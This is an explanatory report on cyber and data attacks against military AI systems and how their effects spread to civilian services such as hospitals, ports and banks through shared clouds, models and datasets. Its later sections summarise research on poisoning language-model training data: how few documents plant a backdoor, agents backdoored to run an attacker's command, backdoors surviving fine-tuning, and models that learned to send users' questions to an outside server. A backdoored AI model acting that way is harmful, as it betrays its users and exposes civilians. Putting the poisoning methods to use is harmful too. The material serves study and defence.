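# Cyber and data attacks on AI systems and their unintended effects on civilian infrastructure

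## AI systems as military targets, and what counts as unintended civilian harm

A non-kinetic attack disrupts a system through code, data or signals rather than physical force. Such an attack on a military system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) can also harm civilians, because armed forces run some of their AI on technology that civilians depend on. Suppose an army rents capacity from a commercial cloud provider for a planning tool that recommends supply routes, and a hospital runs its scheduling software in the same data centres. If an opponent disables the servers to stop the planning tool, the hospital's staff lose the operating theatre schedule and have to work on paper, postpone some operations and send some patients elsewhere.

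The harm could also be less obvious. The planning tool and the scheduling software might both be built on the same base model, a general model that many organisations adapt for their own uses. If the opponent planted a fault in that model, it could put the hospital's waiting list in the wrong order for weeks before anyone noticed. In both cases, the disruption reaches the hospital through a shared layer, which is anything that a military AI system and a civilian service both rely on, such as a dataset, base model, signal or cloud region.

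The hospital example is hypothetical. Few attacks on AI systems themselves have been publicly documented, so much of the evidence about civilian harm comes from attacks on ordinary software and networks, and from physical strikes. "Attack" has its everyday sense here; lawyers use the word more narrowly and disagree about exactly what it covers.

### The parts of an AI system and three ways to disrupt it

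An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and recommend options, such as targets or supply routes, to human decision-makers. An opponent can attack four parts of it. The first is the training data, the examples from which the model learns before it is put to use. The second is the model itself, a large set of numbers, produced by that training, that turns inputs into outputs. The third is the live inputs the model receives in use, such as drone video, radar returns, satellite positions and documents. The fourth is the computing infrastructure that runs the model, including chips, data centres and the network links between them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes military AI as a set of networked, layered and at times interdependent systems, and cautions against treating it as a single weapon.

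Interfering with these parts causes corruption, manipulation or outages. These effects differ most in how quickly people notice them and what it takes to undo them.

Corruption changes what a model has learned. Attackers usually do this through data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly, though they might also tamper with a finished model before its users download it. The effect tends to appear late, because a poisoned model can pass its tests and go into service. If the poisoning planted a backdoor (a hidden fault that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the input), the model seems normal until then. The attacker need not break into a protected system. According to Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Because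 those systems may belong to anyone, poisoning is hard to confine to a military target. It is also hard to reverse. Hershkovitz rates the methods for removing poisoned behaviour from a trained model as immature and costly. The fallback is to retrain the model on clean data, which requires someone to identify which data are clean.

Manipulation feeds a model false input without changing the model itself. An opponent may use an adversarial input, designed to make a working model give a wrong answer, or may spoof a signal, replacing the true one with a false one. (Jamming, which drowns a signal out, deprives the model of an input, so its effect is closer to an outage.) The model gives a wrong answer as soon as it receives the false input, although the operator may not recognise the answer as wrong. Once the false input stops, the model works as before, but nobody can take back the decisions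 people made based on the wrong answer. However, if a system stores its inputs and later learns from them, the false input also corrupts the model.

An outage is the easiest of the three to notice because the system stops responding. Service returns when the servers and links do. The lasting harm comes from work that was not done during the outage, and in a hospital that harm can be serious. If the operation also destroyed stored data or equipment, recovery time depends on the backups and spare parts available.

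The technical literature classifies these attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the property the attacker wants to violate, which the OECD summarises as availability, integrity or privacy. In a separate presentation, Vassilev defines an availability breakdown as disruption of timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. An outage is an availability breakdown, while corruption and manipulation both usually cause integrity violations. Merging corruption and manipulation would be a mistake when estimating civilian harm, because a false input may be gone in an hour while a poisoned model stays in use for years.

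### Why armed forces target an opponent's AI

The simplest reason to target military AI systems is that they now do important work. The United States used a platform called Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that at ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Maven combines many streams of intelligence in one map-based interface, and the version at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools in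 general had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans always make the final decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

Other armed forces are also testing or adopting such systems. In 2025 the British army tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) names Russia, China and Israel as adopters of AI decision support, and cites a report that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

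The more a military depends on an AI system, the more a failure disrupts its work. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. Twenty people cannot do that work by hand if the software stops. The Pentagon also relied on a single company for the language model inside Maven, and its research chief, Emil Michael, has said it will not do so again.

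Chinese military writing sees an opportunity in attacking AI systems. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets data, algorithms and computing power. In one exercise, the defending commander scattered decoy guns and false unit signatures across a desert range. The attackers, relying on sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired on the decoys and gave away their own positions. The decoys endangered no civilians, but other methods in the doctrine, such as poisoning data and striking data centres, could. Most of this evidence comes from training and published military commentary, so it is better evidence of intent than of anything China has done to a working system.

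Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer giving a personal view, makes a similar proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). Conti argues for covertly poisoning the training data of adversaries' military AI, partly because poisoning costs little and detecting it costs a lot. Conti proposes that planners choose triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but accepts that a corrupted system could still misfire and cause destruction. The post gives planners no way to check, once the data are in circulation, that a trigger is that narrow. Conti also concedes that US forces are vulnerable to the same attack because they use open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

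### Dual-use systems and collateral damage

The commercial cloud is a dual-use system, meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services the strikes disrupted. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that, after another strike in Bahrain at the start of April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they were targeting data centres that support the enemy's military and intelligence operations. These strikes were physical, but they show a belligerent giving military use as its reason for hitting commercial computing, and civilian services failing as a result.

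It is unclear how much military AI the damaged buildings supported. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) cites reports that US forces used the AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments and target identification. But an army and a bank that use the same cloud provider may use different servers. Maven operates on classified networks, and the United States has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

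Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects from an operation against a military target. The harm can be direct, for example when malware written for a military planning tool spreads to a hospital's records and deletes them. It can also be indirect, which legal writers also call a reverberating effect, when one service fails and others depend on it. For example, an attack that takes down a cloud region can cause a hospital to lose its schedule. Ambulances then divert to a second hospital, and patients there wait longer even though that hospital never used the cloud.

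The methods for estimating such damage were developed for bombs. *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2016) describes the five steps that US planners follow: they identify the target, check whether protected people or objects are within range, estimate the damage, look for a weapon that would do less damage, and compare the remaining damage with the military advantage. Planners can trust the result for a munition because its blast radius is known, but code has no equivalent measure.

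The existing method of counting collateral damage covers physical harm, so it might not properly register the deletion of a company's entire customer database. *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2017) argues that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage. This matters a great deal for AI because a poisoned model may never physically damage a machine.

The other problem is predicting an attack's side effects. In 2008 the Pentagon took down an online forum that extremists in Iraq were using, and inadvertently caused internet outages in Saudi Arabia and Texas. Romanosky and Goldman ask whether anyone could have foreseen this, and whether it is feasible to map such dependencies before most operations. The forum was not an AI system, but planners attacking a shared cloud region would face the same difficulty of not knowing what else depends on their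 target.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction allows a force to direct attacks only at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Other objects are civilian, and *Challenges of Civilian Distinction in Cyberwarfare* (2016) quotes the treaty rule that they "shall not be the object of attack". *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) treats an AI system in an adversary's command network as a lawful objective. An army's planning tool would therefore probably qualify and a hospital's software would not, while servers that run both may qualify because of their military use. Distinction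 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires, which raises an obvious concern about poisoning public datasets.

Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the judgement depends on what planners could expect beforehand. The rule therefore permits some collateral damage, as Larsson (2025) states in *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations*. Larsson also quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's observation that "military advantage and civilian casualties have no common denominator."

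Precautions are the steps a force must take to spare civilians, even when the expected harm would not be excessive. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods to limit civilian harm, and suspend the attack if circumstances change. What is feasible depends on the situation, though Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. In the cloud example, one precaution might be to disable the planning tool's accounts and leave the servers running.

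### How thin the research is

Larsson searched five academic databases in September 2024 for work on collateral damage from offensive cyber operations. Of the 716 results, 54 passed screening, and Larsson added another 20, found mostly through the references of those papers, for a total of 74. They fall mainly into four groups: legal, ethical, targeting, and econometric work meant to estimate the harm in monetary terms. The legal group is the largest, and only seven papers fit more than one category.

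Definitions of collateral damage differ widely. Some writers keep to the military sense, while Larsson counts unintentional damage from any offensive cyber operation, whoever conducts it. Most civilian harm from such operations falls outside the military sense, so the choice of definition greatly changes the scope of the subject. Methods for estimating the damage are even weaker than the definitions. *Distinction & Proportionality in Cyberwar* (2017) stated that no established method existed and that assessments were therefore subjective and largely inconsistent. Eight years later, Larsson found several proposed models but few, if any, that researchers had tested in simulations or on real data.

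Larsson's review covers AI mainly as a tool that might help estimate collateral damage, and hardly at all as a target. Maathuis and Cools call the non-kinetic targeting of AI systems "underexplored" and demonstrate their assessment model on a single virtual case.

### The order of the questions

Judging whether an attack on an AI system is proportionate requires an estimate of civilian harm, which depends on who is exposed. An assessor therefore first needs to establish who shares the system, for example whether a hospital uses the same cloud region or base model as the military target, or only the same brand of software. The next step is to work out how each kind of disruption would spread through the shared components, since an outage and a poisoned dataset reach different people at different speeds. The assessor can then estimate the scale of the harm, including harm to patients at other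 affected hospitals. The lawfulness of the operation depends on that estimate, as does the choice of measures to limit the harm, which may in turn change the legal judgement. Plans for detecting the tampering and repairing the damage are best made before the operation, because a poisoned model that nobody can identify continues to cause harm after the fighting stops.

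## Working out which civilian services share the targeted system

The practical way to list what a military AI system shares with civilian services is to check who else depends on each of its layers, from its training data down to its power supply.

A civilian service's exposure depends on whether it uses the same data centre, dataset or model as the army. Sharing only a supplier exposes it to very little. A fault planted in a model before its developer distributes it reaches every customer who takes a copy, even if the copies run on unconnected servers. An outage at one data centre reaches only the customers whose work runs there, whatever model they use. An assessor therefore needs an entry as specific as "both run in the same Amazon region", because "both use Amazon" is close to useless.

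### Data, models and software

Datasets are probably the hardest layer to document. Conti admits that US forces use open-source and commercial datasets, but this does not show which civilian models were trained on the same files. After a developer copies a public collection of images or maps, nothing visible connects the copy to the original.

The evidence for base models is better, because companies announce their defence deals. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written for the foundation ICT4Peace, describes how the large developers opened their models to military customers. OpenAI deleted its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Late that year, Meta gave defence agencies access to models based on its Llama family. Around the same time, Anthropic joined with Amazon and the software company Palantir, which builds Maven, to sell its model Claude to defence customers.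 In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. All these companies also sell or give their models to civilians.

Claude, which US forces reportedly used in the war with Iran, is the clearest example of a model with both military and civilian users. The Intercept reports that Anthropic built it partly on 500,000 chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Both groups therefore depend to some extent on that site. An outage there would delay the next version of Claude, but it would not stop a finished version running elsewhere.

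This evidence has two limits. A military customer may use a different version of a model from the one a civilian firm uses, so a fault in one may not exist in the other. The arrangements also change quickly, as the collapse of Anthropic's deal with the Pentagon shows, so a list of shared models may be out of date within months.

Software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs, are easy to overlook. Most AI developers rely on a handful of open-source libraries, of which PyTorch is the best known. The evidence of how far a fault in shared code can spread comes from ordinary software. Ma (2026) reports in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* that in October 2026 security experts rushed to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of all websites. The same month, attackers spoiled food across Europe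 and at US military bases by raising freezer temperatures. A common supplier or controller would explain why freezers in both places were affected, but Ma does not identify one.

### Signals, electricity and cooling

Some shared layers are physical, such as GPS, the satellite navigation system run by the US military. Ships, phones and the clocks in bank networks use its open signal. Military receivers can also use an encrypted signal, so the overlap is only partial. Distance matters in attacks on signals because a jammer or spoofer has a limited range, and civilians outside it still receive the true signal.

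Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model the chips, electricity, water, datasets and skilled workers a country needs to run advanced AI. In their model, an adversary can degrade each of these by physical or non-kinetic means. They point out that the newest AI systems use much more electricity and give off much more heat than earlier ones, so their cabinets need liquid cooling, and older data centres may lack both the power supply and the pipes. If that is right, military and civilian AI will tend to gather in the same few suitable buildings, and a customer who loses access to one cannot simply move to an older site nearby.

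The model consists of cause-and-effect diagrams without measured quantities, so it can be used to identify what to put on the list but not to estimate how much harm would follow. Including electricity and water also extends the list beyond users of AI. A substation that feeds a data centre may also feed nearby homes, and if it failed, the people in them would lose power even if they had never used the cloud.

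### Military work on commercial clouds

The cloud is the best-documented layer. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought commercial computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract worth up to $9 billion. The Department of Defense says the contract allows it to buy "directly from commercial cloud service providers". Orders have passed $3.9 billion, according to officials cited in MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*, and the Air Force was only then moving onto the contract.

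The Pentagon is replacing JWCC with a wider arrangement, the Unified Cloud Marketplace. The official notice, which FedOps reproduces, divides it into a contract for the largest providers, another for software and smaller infrastructure companies, and a third for commercial innovators and small businesses. The launch is behind schedule. It was expected in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in March (MeriTalk, *DOD CIO Says JWCC Next Will Improve Cloud Oversight*), but in August the Pentagon was still preparing to invite bids (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). In September it asked for offers on the core contract, worth up to $21.6 billion (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). Under the new arrangement, an assessor will need to check more than the four big providers.

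JWCC is good evidence that armed forces and civilians use the same companies, but much weaker evidence that they use the same machines. Providers divide their clouds into regions, each made up of many data centres. Microsoft reserves two regions for the Pentagon, served from Des Moines and Northern Virginia, The Intercept reports, while Amazon has similar regions at undisclosed locations and Oracle runs Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. In DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026), the US Navy lists private infrastructure and dedicated connections among the benefits of JWCC because they reduce reliance on any single point. An outage confined to one of these reserved regions would probably spare the provider's civilian customers, but a fault in software that the provider installs in all its regions might affect them too.

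The Pentagon uses both Google's general public cloud and separate networks with no connection to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data are. Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government, covers civilian agencies, the Ministry of Defence and state-owned weapons companies. The public record does not show which applications share the same systems in either case.

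Military systems that handle secret work may still share a cloud provider with civilian services. Knausenberger (2021), then the Air Force's chief information officer, wrote in a memo that the Air Force's cloud platform could already run work classified as Secret on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

### Why outsiders cannot see the sharing

Cloud providers can move work between sites as demand changes, whereas a munitions factory stays in one place and outsiders can watch what goes in and out. Buzatu argues that neither an attacker nor an outside observer can follow individual packets of data or tell which algorithms a site is running at a given moment. Armed forces add to the movement because they want computing close to the fighting to reduce delays. Providers also have ordinary reasons not to publish who runs what, and where, because that would help thieves and competitors.

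The provider may not know either. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is "often technically opaque, even to providers themselves". Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using the company's services. A provider can see that a customer has rented a thousand processors but may have no right, or no technical means, to see what the customer is running on them.

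A hospital normally chooses the region where its provider stores its records, but it does not learn which building holds them or which other customers use that building. The army knows where it has placed its planning tool and has strong reasons not to tell the hospital. The army, the hospital and the provider may together hold all the facts, but nobody has combined them. An attacker starts with less information than any of them, which is one reason it is so hard to establish whether a shared data centre is a lawful target.

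Some information about who shares a system is available. Microsoft publishes the names of its reserved regions, companies advertise defence contracts, and spies presumably learn a good deal more. But these sources reveal more about military users than civilian ones, and estimating harm requires information about the civilian users.

### What the Cloud One breach showed about control layers

An intruder inside the software that manages a cloud could see much more and do more damage. On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). One anonymous source in the report said the hackers had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the platform's control plane. A control plane is the layer from which administrators create servers, grant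 permissions and start or stop applications.

Cloud One automates the "provisioning, configuration, and operation" of computing resources for the applications it hosts, according to the Department of Defense's *Cloud One*. The platform hosts scores of applications, which handle pay, personnel records, logistics and maintenance. One combines air defence radar and other data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. In theory, an intruder in the control plane could check which aircraft were ready to fly or follow the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers did so, who they were or whether they took any data.

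The discovery of the breach caused much of the reported disruption. The Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff could not update applications already on the platform, just as companies across the technology industry were disclosing a batch of serious vulnerabilities. An assessor should therefore count the services that defenders are likely to freeze as well as those an attacker can reach.

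Accounts of the breach's severity conflict. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), quotes one anonymous source who dated the intrusion to early 2026, called it a minor nuisance and said it touched no classified or mission-critical system. NBC News reported that sensitive data may have been exposed, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026). According to The New Indian Express' *US military says cyber systems secure after reports of Air Force hack* (2026), the specialist outlet Federal News Network found its own source for the breach, while the Pentagon said its systems were secure. By 30 November, neither the Pentagon nor the Air Force had confirmed the intrusion.

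None of these accounts mentions harm to civilians or says that the hackers targeted an AI system. The breach is evidence about ordinary cloud software, and it bears only indirectly on what military and civilian services share. Cloud One runs on the same four commercial providers as JWCC, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force's $1.4B 'Cloud One' Contract*. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition* says the platform gives some customers their own environment and puts others in a shared one. But the hackers reportedly reached the control plane of the Air Force's platform, not that of Amazon or Microsoft. If they had reached a provider's own control plane, hospitals and banks could also have been exposed.

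### Inventories of AI components

Better record-keeping could supply part of the missing information. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the base model and its version, the supplier, the datasets used to train or adapt the model, and the libraries it needs. Two widely used formats for these lists have fields for models and datasets, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. If researchers find a backdoor in one version of a model, a firm that keeps such a list can check whether it uses that version. Otherwise, it has to ask each of its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs.

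Use of these formats for AI is still largely voluntary, and the law requires only some of the relevant disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too coarse to show that two models were trained on the same file. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to list their products' main software components, although they need not publish the list.

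Finance is further ahead because, since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and payment firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to supervisors on request. Supervisors can therefore see when many banks depend on the same cloud provider, but not whether an army also uses it.

This limit would remain even if every organisation kept a perfect inventory. Each inventory lists only one organisation's dependencies, so someone has to compare inventories to find the shared ones. An army will keep its inventory secret, partly because an opponent could use it to choose what to poison. The realistic benefit is to civilian organisations, since a hospital or port that knows its own dependencies can act quickly once it learns of a problem with one of them.

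### A port, a payments firm and a hospital

To illustrate the list, suppose an army has a planning tool that recommends supply routes. The tool was trained on a map dataset that a port 4,000 kilometres away also uses, to direct lorries to its gates. It uses a base model that a payments firm in a third country has copied and adapted to detect fraud. The army hosts the tool in a cloud region where a hospital keeps its operating theatre schedule. A bakery across the road from the army's headquarters shares none of these with the tool.

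| Disruption | Port | Payments firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the map dataset | Lorries go to the wrong gates after the next map update | No effect | No effect |
| Someone plants a backdoor in the base model | No effect | Fraud checks may fail when the trigger appears, if the firm copied the model after the tampering and the fault survived adaptation | No effect |
| Someone shuts down the cloud region | No effect | No effect | Staff lose the schedule at once |
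| Someone feeds a false report to the planning tool alone | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Whether a civilian service is exposed depends on whether it shares a layer with the targeted system. The port is on another continent and still gets bad maps, but nothing in the table affects the bakery a few metres from the target. Distance would matter if the opponent spoofed a satellite signal near the headquarters, since the bakery's delivery van might then get lost, but even then its exposure would come from relying on the same signal.

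Small changes in the facts would alter the table. If the payments firm sent each transaction to a server in the army's cloud region instead of holding its own copy of the model, the shutdown would stop its fraud checks as well. If the port's map supplier ran its update service in that region, the port would miss its map updates. An assessor therefore has to ask about suppliers' suppliers, and will eventually reach some who won't answer.

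The method of attack also changes which civilians are at risk. A planner who learned about the hospital might reject the shutdown and poison the maps instead, thinking this was more careful. That would spare the hospital, but it would also affect a port the planner might never have heard of, sending its lorries to the wrong gates.

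## Corrupted training data and how far it travels

Whether poisoned maps would send the port's lorries to the wrong gates depends on how much corrupted data the opponent got into the dataset, what the model learned from it, and whether later training undid the damage. Researchers have measured all three, but nearly always in laboratory experiments on language models, and a model that reads maps or radar returns may behave differently.

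### What poisoning does to a model

Training software runs an example through the model, compares the output with the answer in the example, and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to bring the two closer. It repeats this a huge number of times, treating corrupted examples the same as good ones.

The effect depends on what the corrupted examples have in common. If they are wrong at random, the model loses some accuracy overall, and an army's planning tool misjudges journey times on every road. If they are all wrong about one thing, such as the load limit of a particular bridge, the model gets that limit wrong whenever someone plans a route over the bridge. If the wrong answers always come with the same unusual marker, the model learns to connect the two. This creates a backdoor, and the tool plans routes normally unless a request contains the marker.

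If a model becomes less accurate overall, all its users are affected, but they have a fair chance of noticing. An error targeted at one answer affects only the people who need that answer, and it may continue to affect them for years. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study of warfarin, a blood thinner, which showed that small changes to biomedical data can misdirect a clinical model.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the general loss of accuracy. They trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their measure of damage, Δ, is the relative increase in perplexity, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It roughly followed a power law:

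Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the share of the training text that is poison, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much removing some of the poison reduces the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers. If a little poison had shifted the model smoothly, a would have been 2, and a tenfold cut in the poison would have reduced the damage a hundredfold.

Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. Training that tones down extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but also loses some of what the rare examples teach. If q describes how rare the extreme examples are, the exponent a is q/(q+2) when the amount of data is fixed relative to the size of the model, and 2 − 2/q when data are far more plentiful. With q = 3, a is 0.6 in the first case and about 1.33 in the second, so a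 tenfold cut in the poison would reduce the damage only about 4-fold in the first case but about 21-fold in the second. A partial clean-up may therefore help much less than one would expect. Halder and colleagues offer the link to real language models as a hypothesis, and their experiments used more poison than studies of backdoors do.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This was fairly reassuring, because larger models train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents matters instead. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

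Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They deliberately chose a harmless behaviour to plant, which was writing gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. They compared the perplexity of each model's writing (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

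With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest made little difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The pattern held in two other tests. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

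The size of a dataset therefore offers little protection. A hospital supplier that trains a model on an enormous public collection is no safer than one that uses a small collection, provided both contain all the poisoned documents. A supplier that used a random half of the collection would get about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so it is unclear whether 125 would be enough for the attack to work.

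*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) to do something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

### More harmful behaviour and larger models

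Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They built agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the agents run a command the attacker chose. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used for the initial training. Each model then went through the usual later stages of training on clean data.

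Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other trigger, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so an army or a hospital that ran those tests before adopting one would not have detected the poisoning. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to train one.

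Their main experiments used around 600 times the share of poison that the 250-document study used for its largest model. They also tried a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. At that level, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the weaker trigger. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different triggers and tests, but it suggests that an amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may only rarely produce a harmful action. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 250-document figure to an attack such as misdirecting a convoy.

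### Whether poison survives further training

The port in the earlier example might hope that its own training on local data would remove any poison it inherited. Several teams have tested whether further training does this, with very different results. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026) studied the case of a developer who adapts someone else's backdoored model into a software-writing agent. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, 2026) studied models that had learned to send users' questions to an outside server.

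| Study | Planted behaviour | Effect of later training on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Preference for one company over its rival | Fell from 19 percentage points above a clean model to 2.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Running an attacker's command | Held steady, at 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Malicious output from a software-writing agent | 20% success remained, or 76% if the attacker had hardened the backdoor before release |
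| Lai and colleagues, two models | Passing questions to an outside server | Rose from at most 0.2% to 40–98% on familiar kinds of prompt and 13–30% on new ones |

The percentages measure different things, so they should not be ranked against each other. The findings on model size also conflict. Graf and colleagues found that later training removed more of the planted preference in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that backdoors were strongest in their largest model. One plausible explanation is that a preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training has many chances to correct it, while a backdoor's trigger rarely appears in clean data, so almost nothing there contradicts what the model learned about it.

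The increase that Lai and colleagues found came from reinforcement learning, in which training software rewards good answers. The outside server gave correct answers, so models that consulted it scored better and the reward strengthened the habit. This did not happen when the researchers used less poison at the start. Reinforcement learning would probably not strengthen sabotage in the same way, because a backdoor that made a planning tool choose bad routes would lower the tool's score whenever it was triggered. The finding therefore matters more for a hospital worried about leaking patients' questions than for a port worried about lorries being misrouted.

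Some evidence also suggests that backdoors fade. In the 250-document study, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. Civilian users still can't rely on a set number of training steps to make an inherited model safe.

### Routes from the target to other users

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of web pages would end up in training data. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build their datasets, and simulated the planting to avoid interfering with real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together,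 these rates imply that planted text could reach training data from about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

The estimate is based on one set of filters and could be too high if websites block automated comments. If it is about right, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try to poison nearly 200,000 pages. Poisoned text spread that widely would be available to every developer who uses the archive, whichever army the attacker meant to target.

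Graf and colleagues also warn that the text available in less widely used languages may be easier to saturate. If a country targeted in war uses a language with few speakers, its army and civilian services probably draw on the same small stock of text, so its hospitals and emergency services would be among the most exposed.

An attacker who goes through a base model has to corrupt one developer's model or its data. The most direct figure for this route is the 20% success rate that Zhan and colleagues measured after the adopter's own training. The rate rose to between 74% and 76% when the attacker had designed the backdoor to survive that training. The adopter's training therefore removes most of the danger only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

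Developers also train models on text that other models have written or rewritten. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, such as gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims meant to change what a model says about a subject. The study measured how much poison survives rewriting, which is a little different from training a clean model on a poisoned model's output.

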